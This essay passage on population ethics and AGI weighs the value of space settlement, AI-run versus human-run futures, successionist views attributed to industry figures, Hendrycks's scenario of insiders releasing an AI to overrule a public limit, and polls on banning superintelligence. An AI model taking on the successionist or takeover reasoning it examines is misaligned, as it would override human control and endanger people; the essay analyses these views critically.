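In both Bostrom's and Jones's analyses, future generations can count for almost everything or for nothing, depending on whether it is a loss when a good life never begins. People who think it is a loss also have to ask whether lives on other worlds would be good, and whether it matters if those living them are human.

### Whether more good lives make the world better

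The simplest version of the impersonal view is the total view, which values a world by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. If everyone is equally well off,

value = number of lives × well-being per life.

On this view an empty universe is an enormous loss, even though nobody is there to regret it.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the total view has a consequence he called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100 units. Two trillion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each, barely better than nothing, would have twice the total. On the total view, the second world would be better, which most people find very hard to believe.

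Space settlement makes the puzzle less hypothetical. Bostrom's lower estimate was that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each had only a billionth of the well-being of a person today, their total well-being would be more than 12,000 times that of the present population. Bostrom expects far better lives than that, but on the total view even these would be worth creating if the stars' resources couldn't be used to produce more well-being.

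Parfit also showed why the conclusion is hard to escape. Suppose a world has ten billion people, each with a welfare level of 100, and ten billion others are added at 50 on a planet the first group will never hear of. The new lives are good and harm nobody, so it is hard to say that the world has become worse. Now suppose everyone is at 80 instead. Total welfare is higher and the inequality is gone, which looks like an improvement. But the world now has twice as many people as at the start, all worse off than the original ten billion were. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

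Some philosophers judge a world by its average well-being instead. On this view, settling the universe makes the world better only if the settlers live better than the average person so far. But if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would also make the world better, because it would raise the average. Other philosophers subtract a critical level from each life's well-being before adding up the total. If that level is 20, a life worth 100 adds 80 and a life worth 10 subtracts 10, so enough people with mildly pleasant lives would be worse than a few people in torment. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can meet all of a short list of conditions that each seem obvious. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Ord, Tarsney and Beckstead, agreed that a theory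 is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

The person-affecting view avoids the conclusion more directly, by holding that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, if humanity dies out, the people who die lose their lives, but the settlers who would have lived in other galaxies lose nothing, because they never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

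Most of us agree with part of this, because we think a couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged the child. But nearly everyone also thinks a couple should not have a child who would live briefly in terrible pain. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry, and it is hard to explain why the misery of possible people should count when their happiness doesn't. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has a reason to oppose settlement. If only one in a billion of 10²³ settlers were miserable, there would be 10¹⁴ miserable lives, and on this view the happiness of the other settlers could not make up for them.

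Another difficulty is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes who exists later. Suppose planners can found a colony carelessly now, giving settlers lives worth 20, or wait a century and found one where lives are worth 90. Different people would live in each. The careless choice is bad for nobody, since its settlers would otherwise never have existed, yet it is plainly worse. Defenders of the person-affecting view can reply that we should want future people to be well off, whoever they turn out to be, without wanting more of them. This seems the most believable version of the view, though it is no longer only about effects on particular people.

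| View | Would it be bad if the universe stayed empty instead of filling with good lives? |
|---|---|
| Total | Yes, enormously |
| Average | Only if the settlers would live better than the average person so far |
| Critical level | Yes, if the settlers would on average live above that level |
| Person-affecting | No, unless people now alive want someone to settle it |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | No, and an empty universe would be better if any settlers would be miserable |

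Settlement would still matter a great deal under the compromise many people would like, in which a new happy life adds something but much less than a saved one. If a new life counted for a millionth as much as an existing one, 10²³ settlers would outweigh the present population more than ten million times. To make settlement unimportant, we would have to give new lives no weight at all or cap their total value, and a cap has the odd effects that Wilkinson described.

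### War and suffering among the stars

Settlement could also multiply misery. Suppose a share s of the settlers would have miserable lives, and it takes k good lives to balance one miserable life. Settlement then does more good than harm only if

s < 1/(1 + k).

Suppose one miserable life cancels out k good ones. If k is 10, up to 9% of the settlers could be miserable before the bad outweighed the good. If k is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%. The number of galaxies settled doesn't change these limits, because settling more of them multiplies the good and the bad equally.

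Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that going into space has already made people less safe, because the same rockets can carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour. He expects colonies to increase the danger. Settlers would live in sealed habitats, where a tyrant could control everyone by controlling the air. Over many generations, they would grow so different from people on Earth, and from one another, that these groups would have little reason to trust each other. They could also steer asteroids towards their enemies. Deudney would give up on colonies for the foreseeable future and use space mainly to protect the Earth.

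Rough numbers support his worry about asteroids. An impact like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years, or a chance of about one in a million per century. Colonies that could redirect large asteroids would put the Earth in more danger than it is in now if the chance of one of them doing so in a war were higher than one in a million per century. But this argument applies mainly to the early period of settlement, because once people lived around many stars, an attack on one planet could not kill them all.

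Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that spreading further would not bring peace. Settlers would develop into different species with different beliefs, and no government could keep order among them, since a command to a colony 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive. A colony that couldn't tell what its neighbours were planning might attack first out of fear. The guns that Armstrong and Sandberg describe for launching settlers would also work as weapons. A 30-gram object moving at 99% of the speed of light has the energy of about four million tonnes of TNT. People 100 light-years away would see the launch only about a year before the object hit them.

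But the attacker would gain very little. It would wait about two centuries to learn whether the attack had worked, could hardly bring anything home, and would risk revenge from survivors on other worlds. This makes constant war less likely, though it does not refute Torres, because fear can start a war that nobody profits from. War would also have to be far worse than it has been on Earth to make most lives bad, since even in the twentieth century it caused only about 2% or 3% of deaths.

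Torres also assumes that settlements would diverge, but machines that checked their copies for errors might keep the same goals for millions of years. That could prevent wars, but it would require someone to choose goals for a whole galaxy in advance, with little chance of correcting a mistake.

A peaceful civilisation could still cause a lot of suffering. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every person, and many of them spend their lives in cramped sheds. Digital minds could end up in a similar position. Their owners could copy them cheaply and make them work without pay, and might never learn or care whether they were in pain.

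Optimists reply that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, so people tend to get rid of it when they can. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and today fewer than one in twenty do. A civilisation able to reach other stars could presumably produce meat without animals, cure most diseases and design digital minds that notice damage without feeling agony. Many people would also use their share of the universe to create happy lives, while very few would want to create miserable ones.

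This is a good reason to expect less suffering among anyone with power, but a weaker one for those without it. Farm animals suffered because cramped sheds were cheaper, even if farmers didn't want them to suffer. Much depends on whether people protect powerless minds before there are trillions of them. Nobody could recall machines that had already left at close to the speed of light, and delaying settlement to answer such questions first would lose little, since a delay of 1,000 years puts only about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

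### If AI inherited the universe

The discussion so far has assumed that the settlers would be humans or their descendants. In 2025 a utilitarian critic of AI pauses argued that the usual case for delay, which Bostrom made in 2003, depends on this unstated assumption. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the galaxies empty, but an AI that killed or disempowered humanity might settle them itself. To favor delay on these grounds, an impartial utilitarian, who counts well-being equally whoever has it, needs some reason to think that a universe full of AIs would be worse than one full of humans. The critic suspects that many supporters of delay have no such reason and are simply attached to their own species.

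The critic still thinks it would be a disaster for the people alive at the time if they all died. But concern for them can also count against a pause, as it does in Bostrom's 2026 models, because many would die waiting for better medicine.

On the impersonal view, how much the critic's objection matters depends on f, the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point saves 0.01 × (1 − f) of the value of a human-run future. The table is based on a future lasting a billion years, as in Bostrom's argument.

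| Value of an AI-run future (human-run = 1) | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 1 | None |
| More than 1 | None, because a takeover would be a gain |

So even if an AI-run future would be 99% as good, impartial utilitarians should accept a very long delay. The critic answers that we have almost no evidence about f and should suspend judgment. But people who maximise expected value can't do that, because they have to act on some average value of f. An average of 0.99 would justify waiting 100,000 years, while an average of 1.01 would make them welcome the end of humanity. When such a small and hard-to-measure difference reverses the answer, people should rely less on the calculation.

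One reason to think f is below 1 is that AIs may feel nothing. We know that human lives contain experiences, and if there is only an even chance that AI lives do, an AI-run future is worth half as much on average as a human-led one, other things being equal. The critic points out that many people who worry about AI are functionalists, who think experience depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of, so they can't easily say that advanced AIs would feel nothing. The settlers in a human-led future might also be mostly digital minds, as in Bostrom's higher estimate, so if computers can't feel, much of that future would be worthless too. But people still in charge could investigate this before filling galaxies with computers, and could stay biological if they found that computers can't feel.

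The AIs might also have goals of little value. An AI that wanted only paperclips would create other minds only when they helped it make paperclips, and it need not make them happy. The critic replies that real AIs will learn from human writing and human trainers, so their values won't be random, and that humans might not devote the universe to well-being either. This is fair, since we should compare the AIs' future with the one humans would probably create, not the best one they could. But an AI that killed eight billion people for their resources would have shown that it cared very little about anyone's well-being, so we should expect a worse civilisation after a more violent takeover.

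Lavazza and Vilaça discuss preparing artificial successors in case humanity dies out, and suggest that a superintelligence that ended humanity might itself be an acceptable successor. One weakness of the plan as a safeguard against a hostile AI is that the AI would probably want the computers those successors ran on.

Many people would object to an AI takeover even if the AIs were happy and wise, because the AIs would have killed everyone alive. On the total view, eight billion deaths hardly matter beside 10³⁸ lives at a time, but the same reasoning would justify a genocide if happier people replaced the victims. Most people think it is wrong to kill for such a gain, so they can oppose an AI takeover without believing that humans matter more than other minds.

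Some people defend that preference. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts human evolution from apes with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. A chimpanzee could reasonably prefer a future for its own descendants, even one with less total well-being. Humans likewise have a reason to want human descendants, though an impartial observer would not share it.

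The critic doubts that people care much about the species and offers a test. In one future, everyone now alive enjoys 100 years of paradise and dies painlessly, and then aliens with feelings inherit the world. In the other, everyone now alive suffers two hellish years and dies in pain, and then new humans take over. Most people would surely choose the first, but that shows only that they care more about avoiding hell than about preserving the species. A fairer test would give everyone now alive the same 100 good years in both futures and ask whether they would rather have humans or aliens come after them.

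### People who welcome AI successors

Some people in the AI industry accept or even welcome the idea that AI will replace humanity, a view known as successionism. Google co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligence "just the next step in evolution", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* He has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

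Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI or humans enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that no organisation speaks for humanity or can decide how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In earlier remarks that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, he accepted that AI might "displace us from existence" and said we should not resist.

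Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and accepts that it could still be bad, but he has separate reasons for welcoming it. He thinks the universe is moving from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed beings, and that people should be proud of bringing this about. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. Patel replied that the Nazis were humans too, so calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle whether to trust them with power. He wants people at least to give AI good values, as parents try to do for their children.

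Sutton partly agreed, saying that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. That principle would rule out any takeover by force, but it is hard to reconcile with some of his other remarks. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks quotes him as saying that human extinction "would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back. When David Price, writing in the Wall Street Journal, asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

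Elon Musk's position is less clear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls an August 2014 tweet in which he hoped that humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over control. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres, many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works for Musk's competitor OpenAI, read it as a claim that people are building a successor species.

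But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk has continued to warn about the dangers of AI. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (2026) reports that in January he had presented his companies as the way to save humanity, which he thinks may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Musk's post comparing humanity to a boot loader doesn't say that humans should die out, and people could send AI to the stars and survive on Earth. Still, the comparison understandably alarmed people, because a boot loader has no further purpose once the main system is running.

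In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that the term hides a more common wish in Silicon Valley, for people to merge with machines or upload their minds and become a new species themselves. Torres thinks this would also end humanity as we know it, because the new beings would find ordinary humans useless and want their resources. That is possible but less certain than Torres suggests, because beings who used to be human might have parents or friends who had stayed human, and they would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth.

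Successionists also disagree about what makes the future good. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and thinks people should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". By that standard, galaxies of intelligent machines that felt nothing would be very good, though a utilitarian would think them no better than empty space.

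Successionism is the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces its popularity to the inner conflict of people who build AI while fearing that it could be disastrous. Believing that replacement would be good lets them carry on with a clear conscience. This may explain why some people find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

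### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

Hendrycks worries more about utilitarians than about accelerationists, because the utilitarians' concern for well-being sounds kind and persuades more people. His essay starts from an old objection to utilitarianism, the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure than anyone else from each unit of resources that a utilitarian should give it everything. If AIs could be much happier than humans on the same amount of energy, they would be utility monsters, and the total view would favour giving them the universe.

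In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which they get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies is still two million galaxies. But he is right that the compromise depends on being able to have both the AIs and humans. He thinks utilitarians would almost certainly choose the AIs if they had to choose.

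Hendrycks fears that such a choice may really arise. The public might vote to limit AI's power and keep humans in control, and utilitarians inside AI companies might then release an AI that shared their values and could overrule that decision. If the limit guaranteed human survival but allowed only a tenth of the well-being otherwise possible, then on the total view, releasing the AI would be worthwhile even at a 90% risk of an empty universe.

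That reasoning works only if the limit is permanent. If people could lift it later, a utilitarian would have the same reason to wait that Bostrom gave in 2003, so Hendrycks's argument is strongest against utilitarians who are convinced that humans would never lift it.

Hendrycks's evidence that people in AI companies might gamble in this way is thin. Much of it is personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the most effective ways to do good. He also cites one AI researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names want humanity to die out.

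*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommended the essay as well-informed and urged readers to prepare an answer. One reader replied that anyone who wants a universe of happy AIs must first solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals instead of anyone's happiness. Utilitarians therefore have as much reason as anyone to fear a careless launch. Others pointed out that effective altruists are unusually worried about extinction, and a utilitarian who doubts that AIs can be happy has good reason to keep humans in control.

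A more basic complaint was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because he dislikes its implications. Slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone's well-being equally. He proposes instead that AIs follow "Eigenism", a theory in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected with. This fits how parents feel about their children, but according to one reader, the paper that sets out the theory gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

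People who want humanity to survive don't need such a formula to object to replacing people by force, because the ordinary rule against killing already forbids it. It is harder to judge a case in which nobody dies early and people freely choose, over several generations, to create AI successors instead of having children. On the total view, that would be good if the AIs' lives were better, and on the person-affecting view it would wrong nobody. Anyone who still thinks something would be lost must value the continuation of humanity for its own sake.

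## Whose interests conflict and who should decide

AGI will arrive at the same time for everyone, including people who would have gained by waiting and people who could not have waited. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, no one can choose the timing just for themselves.

### A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old

Mironov uses made-up numbers to compare two arrival dates for AGI. It could arrive in 3 years with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or in 15 years, after a pause, with a 5% chance. In either case, if people survive, AGI has a 20% chance of curing all illnesses, including ageing. He asks which date would suit someone who cared only about their own life.

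The answers in the table come from the simple ageing model used earlier, in which the yearly risk of death is 0.2% at age 40 and doubles every eight years, so it is about 0.08% at 30 and 4% at 75. A cure takes effect at once and gives people Bostrom's 1,400 years, and without a cure they age as they do now.

| Age now | AGI arrives in | Chance of being alive then | Chance that AGI kills them | Chance of being cured of ageing | Average years left |
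|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 99.7% | 20% | 16% | 255 |
| 30 | 15 years | 97% | 5% | 19% | 299 |
| 75 | 3 years | 87% | 17% | 14% | 202 |
| 75 | 15 years | 28% | 1.4% | 5% | 85 |

The 30-year-old should prefer to wait, since she will almost certainly still be alive in 15 years, when AGI will be safer. The 75-year-old should prefer the early date, even though it makes AGI twelve times as likely to kill him. At a 3% discount rate he still prefers it, but the gain is worth only about one year of life now.

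On these numbers, the preference switches from the later date to the earlier one at about age 55. Roughly four in five people alive today are younger than that, so the later date would win easily if everyone voted purely for their own survival, and most of the 75-year-olds would die before it came.

### Priority for the worse off

A vote counts everyone equally, but many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if AGI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

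The old are not obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom concludes that the total length of a life is more plausibly what matters. If medicine keeps improving, people now aged about 80 in rich countries will have the shortest total lives, apart from those who die young, so they would get extra weight.

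This result depends on how fast medicine improves. If death rates stay fixed, as in the table, the 30-year-old can expect to die at 77 and the 75-year-old at 86, which makes the younger person worse off. Life expectancy gains of about two years a decade, the recent pace in the longest-lived countries, would only roughly close that gap.

Bostrom also measures how badly off people are by the lives they would have without AGI. But if AGI killed everyone, a child who died at 10 would have had a far shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age while waiting for AGI. Someone who gives extra weight to short lives should give that child a lot of weight, which is a reason for caution.

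Old people's concern for their grandchildren also complicates the argument. In the example, the early date gives the 75-year-old about 118 more years on average and a 30-year-old 44 fewer. A 75-year-old with three 30-year-old grandchildren would therefore prefer the later date if she cared about each grandchild's years as much as her own. Bostrom accepts that giving priority to the old also gives some extra weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger, but he considers the effect slight.

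Poor countries have younger populations, which might favor waiting, but Bostrom replies that people there still have fewer years left on average. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the difference in average remaining years is much smaller. But the choice in the example depends mainly on who will survive the next 15 years. Even a 20-year-old with three times the model's risk of death should wait, because she would have a 97% chance of surviving that long. The better reason for haste is that many poor people have hard lives now, which AGI might greatly improve.

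That reason applies only if the poor share in the gains. Suppose a cure for ageing took 20 years to reach a poor woman of 75. Even with the early launch, she would have less than a 1% chance of receiving it and a 17% chance of being killed by AGI. If she counted every year equally, she should accept, because a 0.8% chance of 1,400 years is worth 11 years, but with a 3% discount rate she should refuse. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults, 51% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% thought it would narrow it.

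### Why builders may accept more risk

How much risk a person should accept depends on how much they stand to gain. If death counts as zero, someone whose life would become 25% better should accept a risk of up to 20%. Someone whose life would become five times as good should accept up to 80%.

The people who build AGI may well be in the second group, because it might bring them lasting power and a place in history, which they can't get any other way. Money alone probably wouldn't put them there, since a billionaire can already buy nearly everything that money buys.

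Competition adds to the pressure to launch. Mironov points out that if somebody is going to take the gamble, every ruler and chief executive would rather be the one who takes it. A company that expects its competitor to launch may also think that waiting would make it little safer. If every company reasons like this, they may all launch sooner than any of them thinks wise.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the people building advanced AI know the danger. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Häggström suggests that company leaders press on because they think someone else will build it if they don't, trust themselves more than their competitors, are confident of solving the safety problems in time, and face commercial pressure. Distrust has already created competitors. OpenAI's founders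 distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Häggström admits that guessing at other people's motives is risky, and says that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it.

A little survey evidence suggests that people who work in AI are more willing to take risks with it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 52% of those working in AI supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. But the sample can have included few AI workers, and even they supported slow, heavily regulated development more than any other approach.

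### Häggström's demand for consent

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. An AI company that releases a model which might kill everyone risks far more lives, at unknown odds, and does so without asking the people it endangers.

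The comparison is unfair to AGI in one way, because a cure for ageing is worth much more than five minutes. But even people who agree about the benefits may disagree about the risk worth taking for them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

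He wants "democratically legitimate collective consent" rather than permission from every individual. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse, but if everyone could veto a large engineering project, almost none would go ahead. Voters would instead give their consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and they understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

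People will also die during a delay, and they haven't consented either, but in Mironov's example this doesn't favour haste. About 740 million people would die in the 12 years between the two dates. The early AGI has a 16% chance of both sparing humanity and curing ageing, so on average it would save at most about 120 million of them. Waiting lowers the expected number of people killed by AGI by about 1.2 billion. Dying patients have a strong claim to try a dangerous treatment, but they can't try AGI without exposing everyone else to the danger.

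Governments already impose risks without asking each citizen, for example by permitting cars and power stations. In 1945 the American government tested the first atomic bomb although its physicists were not quite certain that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Three of them had concluded that this was very unlikely, but recommended more research. That the government took this risk doesn't show that it was entitled to. Ordinary risks are also much smaller. Britain's safety regulator treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and Aaronson's 2% is 200 times as high. Nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, whereas voters can change a bad rule about cars. Even if a government has the authority to impose a risk, a company doesn't automatically have it too.

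Häggström's proposal also has problems. No institution could hold a worldwide vote, and a majority might outvote the old, who have the least time to wait. Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18 and couldn't vote, although they have the most years to lose. If governments decided on everyone's behalf, the companies might influence them. Experts surveyed by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, named such influence among their main worries. These problems are reasons to design the decision process carefully, but they don't give the companies a better claim to decide alone.

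### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough, or whether it has to come from one country or the whole world.

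The institute published the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey alongside it, describing superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the main answers, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports how few people want AI developed quickly.

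Three other polls worded the question differently. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer poll by Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers a poll of likely US voters, and *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (Slashdot, 2025) summarises a YouGov poll.

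| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, published February 2025 | 2,344 adults | Banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models | 60% in favour |
| United States, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
| United States, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Making companies hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they show they can control it | 82% in favour, 8% against |
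| United States, June 2026 | The same voters | Required safety standards, or a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| United States, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Most people seem to want developers to prove AI is safe before going further, and fewer want to ban superintelligence permanently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

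The sponsors' views may have affected the poll results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the ban, and it told people in its survey that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first. But the polls differ in sponsor and wording, and nowhere near a majority in any of them wanted companies to hurry.

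In the 2025 survey, 58% of Americans called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 56% said the same of exploring and settling space. But 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it. Pollsters didn't ask how much risk of extinction people would accept for these benefits, and people might answer differently if they knew how many people would die during a delay, or how uncertain a cure for ageing is.

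Older people are less eager than the example implies they should be. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, doubt that AGI would cure ageing, or not want a much longer life. But not every survey shows the same pattern. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

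When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, Americans put international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and technology companies fourth. Scientists can estimate the risk of launching such an AI better than voters can, but they have no special authority on how much risk a longer life is worth.

None of this establishes what most people want, since Americans and Britons are only about 5% of humanity. Feelings about AI in general are warmer in much of the world. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. But a person can like today's AI and still oppose superintelligence, so Häggström's majority might exist for a ban, a launch or neither.
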